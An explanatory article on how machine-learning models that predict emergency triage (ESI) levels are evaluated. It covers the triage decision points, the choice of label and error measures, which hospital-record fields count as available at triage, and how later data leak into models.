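# Learning a triage label from what the triage nurse knows: how such clinical models are evaluated

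## Emergency triage and the label a model learns

Emergency triage is the sorting of patients by urgency when they arrive at a hospital emergency department. Departments seldom have a free bed and a free physician for everyone, so someone, usually a nurse, decides who goes first. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The country had more than 143 million emergency visits in 2018. The level the nurse chooses within minutes goes into the hospital's records, and researchers have trained machine-learning models on such records to assign urgency levels. It is hard to test fairly whether a model triages as well as a nurse, and the first difficulty is establishing what the recorded level means.

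### At the triage desk

The triage nurse is usually the first clinician a patient meets. According to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2024), the nurse determines each patient's need for time-critical care and the order in which patients see the treating clinician. The Emergency Nurses Association, which owns the ESI, wants nurses to have experience in both emergency care and triage before using it. Physicians with the right training may also assign a level, though the association considers triage generally a nursing task.

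The nurse asks why the patient has come and when the problem began, takes a short history, looks at skin colour and breathing, and measures the vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen saturation. Hospitals add questions that have no bearing on urgency. Migdal, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Time Cost of Standardized Nursing Screens in the Emergency Department*, observed 200 triage assessments at a hospital in Augusta, Georgia, and timed five such questions. Nurses asked 92% of patients about allergies and 86% about the influenza vaccine, and each question took four to six seconds. A triage record therefore includes both the information that influenced the nurse's decision and information the hospital collected for other reasons.

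Figures for how long triage takes vary. Mostafa and El-Atawi (2025), in *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors*, say a nurse must finish within two to five minutes. *The cost of diagnostic uncertainty*, a time-and-motion study of feverish children at a British emergency department, found an average of 4.5 minutes. Nurses in a survey summarised in Emergency Physicians Monthly's *Has Triage Become an Intrusive Waste of Time?* estimated nine minutes on average, with answers from 1 to 80. Much of the information they collected was not about urgency.

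The level determines the patient's place in the queue and often where in the department they are treated. At the Imam Reza Hospital in Mashhad, Iran, the setting of *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, staff send levels 1 and 2 to an acute section, level 3 to an examination section and levels 4 and 5 to an outpatient section. The Australian, Canadian and Manchester scales also give each level a recommended maximum wait to see a physician, but the ESI does not.

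### The four decision points

The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order, which the association labels A to D. One of the association's practice cases is a 57-year-old who has been coughing for several days and had a temperature of 38.3°C the night before. The association's commentary on the case turns almost immediately to the vital signs, but a nurse can apply its criteria to this patient starting from question A.

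At **decision point A**, the nurse decides whether the patient needs a life-saving intervention at once. Help with breathing, emergency drugs, and large volumes of fluid or blood all count. Even an urgent brain scan for a suspected stroke does not, because it is a diagnostic test, not a treatment. A patient who needs a life-saving intervention is assigned level 1, and the process ends. The coughing patient is awake and giving a history, and so does not need one.

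**Decision point B: is this a high-risk situation?** Level 2 is for patients who are stable for the moment but may deteriorate, who are newly confused, or who are in severe pain or distress. Examples include chest pain that suggests a heart attack and fever in someone on chemotherapy. The decision depends heavily on the nurse's judgement. The nurse must consider level 2 for a pain score of 7 out of 10 or more, but does not have to assign it. A patient who rates the pain of an injured limb at 10 can wait with ice and painkillers, while a patient with severe pain from a kidney stone should get level 2. The coughing patient appears to have pneumonia or a viral illness, with no confusion or severe pain, and goes on to the next question.

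At **decision point C**, the nurse estimates how many resources the patient will need. A resource is a type of test or treatment that the department will use before it can send the patient home, admit them or transfer them. Two or more resources mean level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. The nurse counts types, so a blood count and a urine test are one resource (laboratory work), while a blood count and a chest radiograph are two. Intravenous drugs count as a resource, but tablets, crutches and prescriptions do not. For the coughing patient, a nurse would probably expect blood tests and a chest radiograph, which gives level 3.

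**Decision point D: do the vital signs give reason to reconsider the level?** For adults, they do if the heart rate is above 100 beats a minute, the breathing rate is above 20 breaths a minute, or the oxygen saturation is below 92%. The coughing patient's heart rate of exactly 100 is within the limit, but the patient breathes 26 times a minute and has a saturation of 90%, so the nurse should raise the level from 3 to 2.

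A vital sign outside its limit does not automatically raise the triage level. In another of the association's cases, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain, vomiting and constipation has a heart rate of 102 and otherwise normal vital signs. She will need laboratory tests, fluids and probably a scan. The nurse judges her heart rate to be barely out of range and leaves her at level 3.

Levels 3, 4 and 5 depend on decision point C, where the nurse predicts what other clinicians will order over the next few hours. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) analysed the records of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, and 82% of patients had one of these three levels. The prediction also depends on local habits, so two nurses can reason identically about the same patient and assign different levels. The association holds that a patient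 should need the same general resources in any department, yet in its own example a healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 where the department routinely takes throat cultures and level 5 where it does not.

The association treats the triage level as a judgement on the patient at first encounter. A nurse may raise it if the patient gets worse in the waiting room, but nobody should change it once a physician or other treating provider has seen the patient. The label therefore has a fairly definite decision moment, when the nurse chooses a level and a model would have to choose one too.

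The scale's rules have changed over the years, which matters for models trained on old records. The emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel developed the idea in 1998, and two university hospitals adopted the scale the next year. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, published a handbook for version 4 in 2005 and an updated edition in 2012. The Emergency Nurses Association took over the scale in 2019 and issued version 5 in 2023. Its *List of updates to ESI Handbook* (2025) lists only small corrections since then. Version 5 keeps the four decision points but drops two questions from point B. The association explained that nurses in crowded departments had tended to set the level by the beds available, and that the new wording should keep their attention on the patient. Version 4 is still in use, and clinicians in the 2026 study *Emergency Severity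 Index Stratified by Post-Triage Lactate* assigned levels with its German edition. Most of the large collections of visits date from the version 4 years, so some of their labels presumably reflect how full the department was.

### Two things a model can learn to predict

A supervised-learning model learns from examples that already have answers. In triage, each example is a past visit. The inputs include age, vital signs and the typed reason for the visit, and the label is the answer the model has to reproduce. Training adjusts the model until its answers fit the labels of many thousands of visits, and researchers then test it on visits they kept out of training.

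Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *From Triage to Discharge*, a survey of language-processing research in emergency departments, write the task as picking the most probable level *y* given the inputs *x*:

ŷ = argmax p(y | x), with y in {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}

For the coughing patient, *x* would hold the complaint and the measurements. A model might give level 2 a probability of 0.6, level 3 a probability of 0.3 and the other levels very little, so its answer would be level 2. The levels are ordered, but Srirag and colleagues found that most researchers treat them as five unrelated categories. Mistaking a level 1 patient for a level 5 then counts as no worse than mistaking the same patient for a level 2.

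The label can be either the triage level that the nurse recorded or a later outcome, such as hospital admission, intensive care or death. Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used the nurse's level in *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, and believed they were the first to do so. They describe a 2017 system by Levin and colleagues that used later outcomes. It had three models to predict critical care, emergency procedures and hospital admission, and it converted the predicted probabilities into urgency levels using chosen thresholds.

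A later outcome is a fact about the patient, not one nurse's opinion, but Ivanov and colleagues object that it often doesn't reflect how urgently the patient needed care. A patient with anaphylaxis, a violent allergic reaction, needs treatment within minutes and may go home the same day, as may many patients with opioid overdoses or low blood sugar. A model trained to predict admission could rank such patients as low risk. The association likewise notes that the likelihood of going home has no bearing on a level 1 assignment. Predicting death or intensive care also does little to separate levels 3, 4 and 5, which differ in expected resources. The nurse's own level covers the whole scale, but the studies that the association cites put nurses' accuracy at only about 59%, and a model that imitated the labels perfectly would reproduce the nurses' mistakes.

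### Counting right and wrong answers

Every performance measure compares a set of answers with a reference standard, the answers that researchers have decided to treat as correct. The counts below come from Nguyen (2026), *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, which examined 418,025 adult visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. The reference standard was a critical outcome, meaning death in the emergency department or the hospital, or admission to intensive care within 24 hours. The answers being tested were the nurses' triage levels, reduced to two groups.

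| Level the nurse assigned | Critical outcome | No critical outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,260 | 141,144 | 163,404 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 3,147 | 251,474 | 254,621 |
| Total | 25,407 | 392,618 | 418,025 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the outcome whom the nurse placed in the urgent group, here 87.6% (22,260 of 25,407). *Specificity* is the share of patients without the outcome whom the nurse placed in the less urgent group, here 64.1% (251,474 of 392,618). *Accuracy* is the share of all patients whose group matched their outcome, here 65.5%. Accuracy can mislead when the outcome is rare. A rule that put every one of these patients in the less urgent group would be 93.9% accurate but would miss everyone who died or went to intensive care.

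*Under-triage* means assigning a less urgent level than the reference standard, and *over-triage* a more urgent one. In the table, 3,147 visits count as under-triage, which is 12.4% of the patients with a critical outcome but 0.75% of all visits. Researchers report both kinds of percentage under the same name. Sax and colleagues found under-triage in 3.3% of all visits, using a different reference based on the treatments and resources each patient went on to use. The denominators and definitions differ, so the figures cannot be used to rank the two sets of hospitals. When researchers score all five levels against a five-level reference, every answer is a match, an under-triage or an over-triage, so the three rates add up to 100%.

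The 141,144 visits in the top right cell count as over-triage against this reference, but many were correct uses of level 2, which is for patients who might deteriorate. For example, a patient with worrying chest pain whose heart turns out to be healthy falls in that cell, even though the nurse triaged them correctly.

The AUC (area under the curve), which Nguyen calls the C statistic, does not require a dividing line between urgent and less urgent. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome was given a more urgent level than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The nurses' levels scored 0.818 for patients aged 18 to 64 and 0.754 for those aged 80 and over, so the scale ordered the oldest patients less well. Triage staff still have to draw a dividing line, and the AUC does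 not show where it should go.

### The question Ivanov and colleagues raised

In 2020 Ivanov and colleagues noted that nobody knew whether a model could accurately predict the ESI level from only the information the nurse had at triage. Their model, KATE, trained on visits to two US hospitals, agreed with expert reviewers more often than the nurses did. The significance of such a result depends largely on how strictly the study limits the model to that information.

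One condition is that the inputs contain only what the nurse knew at triage. Suppose researchers extract the coughing patient's record a year later, and it contains an order for a chest radiograph and a dose of intravenous antibiotics. A model with access to those entries can count resources instead of predicting them. Srirag and colleagues report that evaluations of triage models typically use notes or records containing information that staff added during the visit, and that this inflates apparent accuracy.

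Whether a patient's triage level counts as correct can depend on the reference standard. If the 57-year-old improves on oxygen and antibiotics and goes home without intensive care, level 2 is still correct under the association's rules, but it is over-triage if the researchers define urgency by death or intensive care. A model that learned from nurses will tend to score worse against the second standard than the first, even with the same predictions.

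When a model is compared with a triage nurse, the nurse has given each patient one level, which yields a single pair of sensitivity and specificity. The model gives probabilities, so researchers can choose the threshold where the results look best. The nurse also saw the patients in person, whereas the expert reviewers who set the correct levels for KATE's test worked from the triage record, as the model did.

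## Which data count as available at triage

A model may use only what the nurse knew at triage, but this is hard to determine from a stored hospital record because staff enter information minutes or hours after the event, correct it later, and often record the time of the event instead of the time of entry.

### Event time, storage time and the decision moment

Suppose the nurse assigns the coughing 57-year-old a level at 10:05, the decision moment. Each entry in the record has an *event time*, when something happened to the patient, such as a blood draw, and a *storage time*, when a person or a machine saved the entry. An entry is usually readable as soon as it is saved, but it may become readable later if, say, a laboratory's computer sends its results in batches.

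MIMIC, a family of public research databases drawn from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, defines these times. According to the documentation for its *labevents* table, each laboratory result has a "charttime", usually when staff took the specimen, and a "storetime", when care providers could have seen the result. The notes on an older release give the laboratory's turnaround as 4 to 12 hours. Suppose staff draw the coughing patient's blood at 10:20 and the result arrives at 15:00. A researcher who sets the decision moment at 10:30 and filters by charttime will give the model a result that nobody in the department could see until 15:00.

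Times for bedside measurements are less precise. According to MIMIC's general notes on time, nurses used to chart observations on paper in hourly blocks and kept the habit on computers, so a value from 04:23 may carry the time 04:00. In one example, a nurse charts a heart rate for 04:00 and validates it at 04:40. The charted time can also be later than the measurement, as when a nurse assesses a patient's consciousness at 03:50 and charts it for 04:00. An event time can therefore be wrong by half an hour or more, whereas a triage assessment takes a few minutes.

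The rule for inputs uses the storage time. Write *d* for the decision moment and *s(v)* for the storage time of a value *v*. Then:

*v* is an allowed input if *s(v)* ≤ *d*

If a value became readable only after someone stored it, the later time replaces *s(v)*. The rule applies to each saved version of an entry. For example, if the nurse's note at 10:05 mentions a cough and a colleague adds the radiograph's findings at 11:40, only the first version is allowed.

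Read strictly, the rule can exclude data that the nurse used. A nurse may see 90% on the oxygen monitor, decide on level 2 and type in the number a minute later, too late for the model to use it. A practical solution is to run the model when the nurse saves the triage form, which gives everything on the form the same storage time. However, the nurse's own level is also on the form, and the ≤ condition would allow it as an input. The rule therefore needs an exception that excludes the level from the inputs when it is also the label.

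### The usual fields, one by one

In the table below, a field is "doubtful" if staff store it before the decision for some patients and after it for others, or if the database may hold a later version.

| Field | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Allowed | Registration staff enter them, or the hospital has them on file |
| Arrival mode (ambulance, on foot) | Allowed | Staff know it when the patient comes through the door |
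| First vital signs | Allowed | The nurse measures them in order to choose the level |
| Complaint as typed | Allowed | Staff type it at registration or triage |
| History already on file | Allowed | Staff stored it during earlier visits |
| Complaint code | Doubtful | Someone may choose the code later, knowing the diagnosis |
| Medication reconciliation (the list of drugs the patient takes at home) | Doubtful | Staff may take the list at triage or hours later |
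| Repeated vital signs | Doubtful | Staff measure them during the wait or after treatment has begun |
| Edited triage note | Doubtful | The final text may include findings from later in the visit |
| Revised level | Doubtful | A nurse may have raised it when the patient got worse |
| Laboratory results | Excluded | Staff usually take the specimens after triage, and results take longer still |
| Imaging, orders and drugs given in the department | Excluded | They are the treatment that follows triage, and many are the resources the nurse has to predict |
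| Diagnoses | Excluded | Clinicians reach them during the visit and coders enter them after it |
| Disposition (home, admitted, transferred, died) | Excluded | It is how the visit ended |

The status assumes normal practice, and a time stamp can override it. A blood result from a clinic visit last week counts as history on file. A finger-prick blood sugar reading is also allowed if the nurse takes it during triage and saves it on the form. But history on file is allowed only as it stood when the patient arrived. Coders assign a visit's diagnoses after the patient has left, so if the patient returns the next morning, those codes may not exist yet at triage.

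Excluding every doubtful field throws away information that the nurse had. For instance, most triage nurses ask about regular medicines. If a hospital keeps an audit log, which holds every saved version of an entry with its time, it can apply the rule to each visit separately. Most researchers have an extract with only the final value of each field, so they have to include or exclude the whole column.

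### What MIMIC-IV-ED records, and when

The most commonly used public dataset is the emergency module of MIMIC. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes about 425,000 emergency stays between 2011 and 2019, in six tables.

| Table | Contents | Times | Use at triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| edstays | Arrival and departure, sex, race, arrival transport, disposition, hospital admission number | Arrival and departure | Only what staff knew on arrival |
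| triage | First vital signs, pain score, complaint, nurse's level | None | Allowed, except the level when it is the label |
| vitalsign | Later vital signs and heart rhythm | Charting time | Doubtful |
| medrecon | Drugs taken before the visit | Charting time | Doubtful |
| pyxis | Drugs from the department's dispensing machine | Dispensing time | Excluded |
| diagnosis | Billing codes | None | Excluded |

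None of the six tables has a storage time, so the rule as written cannot be applied to MIMIC-IV-ED. Researchers have to work from event times or from their knowledge of what each table is for. They get laboratory results with both event and storage times only if they link the module to the main MIMIC-IV database.

The edstays table needs the most attention because each row covers the patient's whole stay, from arrival to departure. Johnson and colleagues explain that the hospital admission number is filled in only for patients who went on to a hospital stay, so its presence reveals the outcome that an admission model has to predict. The module does not include age, so researchers get an approximate age from a linked table.

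The triage table, which matters most here, has no timestamps. MIMIC's *The triage table* recommends using the patient's arrival time as the closest approximation. *Curation and Analysis of MIMICEL* (Wei, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) turns the dataset into a log of each patient's path through the department, which requires a time for every event, so it sets triage at one second after arrival. This keeps the events in a sensible order, but measuring blood pressure takes longer than a second. Anyone who used that time as the decision moment and applied the rule strictly would have to exclude the vital signs taken at triage.

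In practice, researchers count whatever is in the triage table as available at triage. This is reasonable because MIMIC describes the table's contents as information from when staff first triaged the patient. The assumption is weakest for the triage level. The table records one level per visit without a time, so nobody outside the hospital can check whether a nurse entered it at the desk or raised it an hour later.

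Wei and colleagues print a sample of three visits by one patient. In two of them, the first entry in the table of later vital signs comes two or three minutes after arrival and repeats the temperature and pain score from triage exactly. That entry may well be the triage measurement with its time recorded. If the pattern holds across the dataset, it would give a better estimate of the triage time than the arrival time does for many visits, but three visits are too few to tell.

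The same sample shows why it is doubtful that medication reconciliation counts as available at triage. Staff charted the list 18 minutes after arrival on the first visit, and 4 hours 12 minutes and 4 hours 22 minutes after arrival on the other two. MIMIC's *The medrecon table* states only that staff ask about current medicines on admission to the department. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a study in which language models were asked to choose the more urgent of two patients, includes medication history among the features "recorded at arrival", but these times suggest that it often isn't. Medicines are an odd case under the rule because the patient was already taking them before the visit, but staff may not record them until hours after the triage decision.

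Later vital signs have a similar problem. According to MIMIC's *The vitalsign table*, staff take them every one to four hours, and by then the patient may have had oxygen or fluids. Researchers may want to use them because some triage values are missing. In the triage table, 23,415 rows lack a temperature, only 680 of them because identifying text was removed. Some of these rows probably belong to very sick patients, since staff at this hospital stop triage for level 1 patients and take them straight to a room. Filling such a gap with the next available reading means using a value taken during resuscitation.

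A triage nurse can see how many people are waiting when a patient arrives, but researchers cannot recover this number from MIMIC-IV-ED. To protect privacy, the curators moved each patient's dates by a different random amount. The order of events for any one patient is still correct, but two patients with the same date were not necessarily in the department together. A live hospital system could supply the number at the time of the triage decision, and it would be an allowed input.

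The emergency department in *A simulation-based optimization approach for the calibration of a discrete event simulation* (2021) records when triage starts but usually not when the patient arrived, so the wait before triage usually can't be measured. For testing a triage model, a missing arrival time is less of a problem than a missing triage time, because the start of triage gives the time of the decision to within a few minutes.

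### Before and after the blood results in Malta

In *Predicting Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level, hospital admission, and admitting ward*, Agius, Cassar and colleagues (2025) made predictions at two points in the same visits, which gives some idea of how much the cutoff for available data matters. They used 653,546 visits by 257,495 patients to Mater Dei Hospital, Malta's main public hospital, from 2017 to 2022. Their models use XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

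Stage 1 is meant to represent triage. Its inputs are the complaint category and sub-category, age group, sex, region, method of entry, part of the day, season, and whether the patient had imaging in the department. Stage 2 adds eight blood results, including haemoglobin, white cell count, kidney function and troponin, a marker of heart damage. The models predict priority (reduced to high or low), admission and, for admitted patients, the ward.

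| Target | Accuracy, Stage 1 | Accuracy, Stage 2 | AUC, Stage 1 | AUC, Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, high or low | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Admission | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Main ward category | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Specific ward | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

About 62% of visits were low priority and 69% ended without admission, so always predicting the more common outcome would give baseline accuracies of 0.62 for priority and 0.69 for admission. Adding the blood results raised the share of admitted patients the model identified from 74% to 79%, but the share of high-priority patients it identified stayed at 59%.

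Timing explains the difference between the two targets. The nurse chose the priority before the blood results existed, so the results can help predict it only by reflecting something the nurse noticed, such as how ill the patient looked. Doctors had the results when they decided on admission. A later decision moment therefore helps most with targets that are themselves settled late, and a researcher who tests only on the nurse's level could include a good deal of later data and see little change in the score.

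Stage 1 does not use only triage data, however, because its inputs include whether the patient had imaging, which is known only later in the visit. Imaging was the third most important of the nine inputs for predicting admission, with 19% of the total importance in XGBoost. Its share fell to 2% in Stage 2, which included the blood results. Importance scores are rough, but this drop fits the idea that imaging acted as a sign in Stage 1 that doctors were worried about the patient. If so, the gap between the stages is smaller than the true gap between a model limited to triage data and one with blood results.

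Stage 1 also lacks the vital signs, which any triage nurse would have. Removing imaging would probably lower its scores and adding vital signs would probably raise them, but the published figures do not show which effect is larger. It is also unclear whether the complaint categories were available at triage. Patients at Mater Dei describe their symptoms at a registration desk before the nurse calls them, so a category chosen there would count as available, but one that staff chose or corrected after the examination would not.

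Agius and colleagues replaced missing values with zeros or a "missing" label, and they note that XGBoost can learn from patterns of missing data. The Stage 2 model can therefore learn from which tests doctors ordered as well as from the test results, so part of that stage's gain may come from the decision to test.

### Choosing an earlier or a later moment

The right decision moment depends on how the model will be used. A hospital could run a model at registration, before anyone has measured anything, to decide whom the triage nurse should see first. Without the imaging field, the first Maltese stage would come close to this. The hospital could also run a model when the nurse saves the triage form, to check or suggest the level, or an hour later, to warn doctors about patients who are getting worse. Each choice allows different inputs. A later moment raises the scores but leaves fewer decisions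 for the model to influence, since the patient's place in the queue, for example, is set long before blood results arrive.

*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts the triage level from data available at the moment of triage. For 418,100 adult visits in MIMIC-IV-ED, it uses demographics, arrival mode, triage vital signs, pain score and the complaint, and excludes everything recorded after triage. The study repeats this on a second emergency dataset, MC-MED, without the pain scores. Measured against the nurse's level, a model with only the structured data under-triaged 19.2% of the MIMIC visits, and a model with only the complaint text under-triaged 18.5%. A simple combination of the two reduced this to 14.5%. The complaint, often just a few words, was about as useful as all the structured data together, so it is important to know that staff typed it before the decision and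 that nobody has edited it since.

In *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage*, Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden (2026) use only data from the first hour after arrival, mainly to predict death in hospital. They compare a full set of first-hour data, including early blood tests, with a reduced set meant to resemble what responders with little equipment could collect at a mass-casualty scene. On 10,000 patients from MIMIC-IV-ED, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.809 with the full set and 0.750 with the reduced one. They call the loss modest and conclude that early vital signs hold much of the useful information.

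That conclusion calls for caution because the reduced set, called "vitals only", also includes the patient's level of consciousness and the type of breathing support, up to a ventilator. Someone on a ventilator within an hour of arrival has usually been treated already. These extra entries also seem to matter a great deal. Removing only heart rate lowered the AUC from 0.750 to 0.599, and removing any other single vital sign had about the same effect. Yet breathing rate by itself scored 0.602. Removing one of five measurements should not lower the AUC that much, so the sets with a sign removed probably lacked the consciousness and breathing-support entries as well. If so, the AUC for the vital signs alone is well below 0.750.

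The scores were also measured on a much sicker group than the people who come to a triage desk. In this sample, 45% of patients went to intensive care within 24 hours, whereas about 6% of the adult visits that Nguyen examined ended in intensive care within 24 hours or in death.

A window that starts at arrival also covers different amounts of care for different patients. An hour after arrival, one patient may be back in the waiting room with nothing new in the record, while another may have seen a physician and been given oxygen and a set of blood tests. The model then has the most data on the patients whom staff already considered urgent. Blood tests also have both a specimen time and a result time. Solaiman and colleagues take the earliest value of each test within the hour, and if they selected by specimen time, many of those results would have reached staff after the hour.

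A first-hour window is reasonable for a deterioration alarm but a poor choice for comparing a model with the triage nurse, who decided within minutes of meeting the patient, without the information other staff gathered later in the hour.

### The nurse's level as an input

Some researchers use the nurse's triage level as an input when the target is an outcome such as admission or death rather than the level itself. *Validating Emergency Department Admission Predictions Based on Local Data Through MIMIC-IV* (2025) describes an earlier admission model, also trained on MIMIC-IV-ED, whose key predictors included the nurse's level and the waiting time. Under the rule, the level counts as available because it exists when triage ends, but the waiting time does not, because nobody yet knows how long the patient will wait.

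Whether the triage level should be allowed as an input depends on what the model is for. If the model runs after triage, to warn the bed manager that a patient will probably need a ward, the level is already stored and readable, so there is no reason to withhold it. The level is also useful, since it may reflect things the nurse saw but nobody wrote down, and in Nguyen's data it ranked patients by risk fairly well on its own.

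The case against giving a model the nurse's triage level is strongest when researchers want to know whether the model can do the nurse's job. If a model that has the level predicts death better than the level alone, this shows that the nurse and a computer together do better than the nurse, but not that the computer could triage by itself. The model would also lack this input if nurses stopped assigning levels, and its predictions could drift if nurses changed how they assign them, as they may when a department moves from version 4 to version 5 of the ESI. The level also affects the outcome, because a patient at level 2 usually gets a bed and treatment sooner than one at level 3, and may survive because of it.

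Solaiman and colleagues include the triage level in their full set but not in their reduced one. Their earlier study, *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark* (Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman, 2025), included it in both, even though a responder at a mass-casualty scene would not have a level assigned by a hospital nurse. That study had only 222 visits by 64 patients, and its models did better with the reduced set than with the full one, so little can be concluded from its scores.

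In the larger study, the biggest improvement over the reduced set came from adding what the researchers call observations. Average precision, which measures how well the model puts the patients who die at the top of its list, rose by 0.071, and adding blood tests then raised it by less. But the observations include both the pain score and the triage level the nurse assigned, so some of the gain may come from the nurse's own judgement. Rerunning the model with the pain score but without the triage level would show how much.

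## How later records leak in and how this is prevented

Most temporal leakage is accidental, unlike giving a model the nurse's level, which a researcher does knowingly and a reader can find in the list of inputs. A stored record shows a visit as it looked when it was over, so it contains information that did not exist, or that nobody could read, when the triage decision was made. A model trained on that record performs well on old visits and worse at the triage desk, where the information is missing. Leaks enter by several routes, and closing one does not close the others.

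### Fields that staff fill in later

After a visit, coders assign diagnosis codes from the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). A research dataset may list these codes beside the patient's age and arrival time, as if staff had known them all at the same time. The row for the coughing 57-year-old would include a code for pneumonia and perhaps one for respiratory failure, and a triage model given those codes could predict the label almost without the vital signs.

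To measure leakage from diagnosis codes, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict death in hospital using only the codes from the same admission, without vital signs, blood results or drugs. The data covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, and death occurred in 2.0% of admissions. On admissions kept out of training, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976, XGBoost 0.973 and a random forest 0.971. Published models that also used the rest of the record had done worse.

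The most influential codes explain the result. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113 and a code for palliative care by 98. These codes describe dying or events close to it, so they come too late to serve as a warning. XGBoost also ranked superficial injury to the cornea 17th among its inputs, which is harder to explain. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code may indicate that someone had time to record it.

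Ramadan and colleagues then looked at how common the mistake is. In November 2024 they searched for prediction studies based on MIMIC, sorted them by citations per year and went down the list until they had 100. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, although MIMIC's documentation warns against it. The review covers only MIMIC and favours often-cited work. They suspect that private datasets are no better, but say they have no evidence. Their experiment doesn't show how far the codes inflated each of the 37 results, since a model that already has blood pressure and laboratory results presumably gains less from the codes than a model with no other inputs.

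Some codes describe things that staff knew from the start, such as a broken arm or long-standing diabetes. Many records mark these with a "present on admission" flag. The flag doesn't make these codes usable as model inputs, because coders assign it after the codes, and neither exists when the triage decision is made.

A field can leak simply by having a value, as MIMIC's hospital admission number does. Pokharel and colleagues took some sociodemographic fields from a table that covers only admitted patients, so if the language model saw those fields, a filled one revealed that the patient had been admitted.

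### Fields that someone overwrites

Suppose the registration clerk types "cough" as the 57-year-old's complaint at 09:51, and a physician changes it to "pneumonia" at 11:45, after seeing the radiograph. A database that keeps only the current value then holds "pneumonia" instead of "cough". *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 40 such problems, drawn partly from the researchers' own project on bloodstream infections at the University Hospitals Leuven. They report that most record systems do not keep a full history of changes, so the earlier word is usually lost.

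The timestamp on an overwritten field may record when the field was created or when it was last changed, and either can mislead. If the complaint carries the time of its last change, a filter that drops everything after 10:05 removes it, and the model loses the word "cough", which the nurse had. If it carries the creation time, the filter keeps it, and the model receives "pneumonia" as though the clerk had typed it at 09:51. Albu and colleagues want the people who extract the data to state which time they supply, and researchers to ask the system's users how often a field changes.

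The label can also change after triage. If a colleague later raises a level 3 to a 2 and the dataset keeps only the 2, a model that predicts 3 from the triage data is scored as under-triaging, even though it agreed with the nurse who had the same information. Restricting the inputs to what was known at triage does not fix this, because the later information is in the label.

### Variables that the triage level causes

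The level the nurse assigns affects what happens to the patient next, and the record contains most of those later events. A level 2 patient gets a monitored room, a short wait, and perhaps an *order set*, which is a prepared bundle of tests and treatments for a suspected problem such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection). A model trained to predict the level can infer it from any of these. If a department sends levels 1 and 2 to one area and level 3 to another, the name of the area is enough to distinguish level 3 from the other two.

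The same thing happens with diagnoses. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, gives the example of a sepsis model that a technology company released to hospitals across the United States. One of its inputs was whether the patient already had a prescription for antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In triage research, *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) describes removing the ESI level and related fields, the most obvious variables of this kind, before asking language models to assign a level.

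Checking timestamps does not catch every leak. A nurse who sees that a 57-year-old patient is struggling to breathe may request a monitored bed at 10:02 and save the triage form at 10:05. The request is recorded before the form is saved, but the nurse made it only because they had already decided how urgent the case was.

There is still a case for using such variables. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, point out that clinicians use them too. A radiologist, for example, wants to know who ordered a film and why, as well as what it shows. They see no reason why a model shouldn't use the same information to perform better. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models had only administrative data and a log of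 the care team's activity, with no vital signs, blood results or notes. These models performed nearly as well as published ones that had the full record. But in a triage model meant to do the nurse's work, these variables raise the same problem as the nurse's level, because many of them result from the nurse's decision and would disappear if the model made it first.

### Patients chosen by what happened later

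Later information can leak into a dataset even when every input was known at triage, if researchers select visits using facts that nobody knew then. For example, a nurse gives level 4 to a man who seems to have indigestion. He waits five hours, goes home before a physician sees him, and returns by ambulance that night with a heart attack. The record of his first visit has no diagnosis or test results, so a researcher who keeps only complete records will drop it. That visit was an under-triage, which the study should count. Leaving it out makes the nurse's triage look more accurate than it was, and does the same for a model that would have made the same mistake.

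If the label is the nurse's own triage level, patients who left unseen have a label, so there is no reason to drop them. If the label comes from later treatment or outcomes, it is missing for these patients. Counting them as not urgent would be a guess, and dropping them lets later records leak in. One option is to report how many there were and score the model twice, first assuming that all of them were urgent and then that none were.

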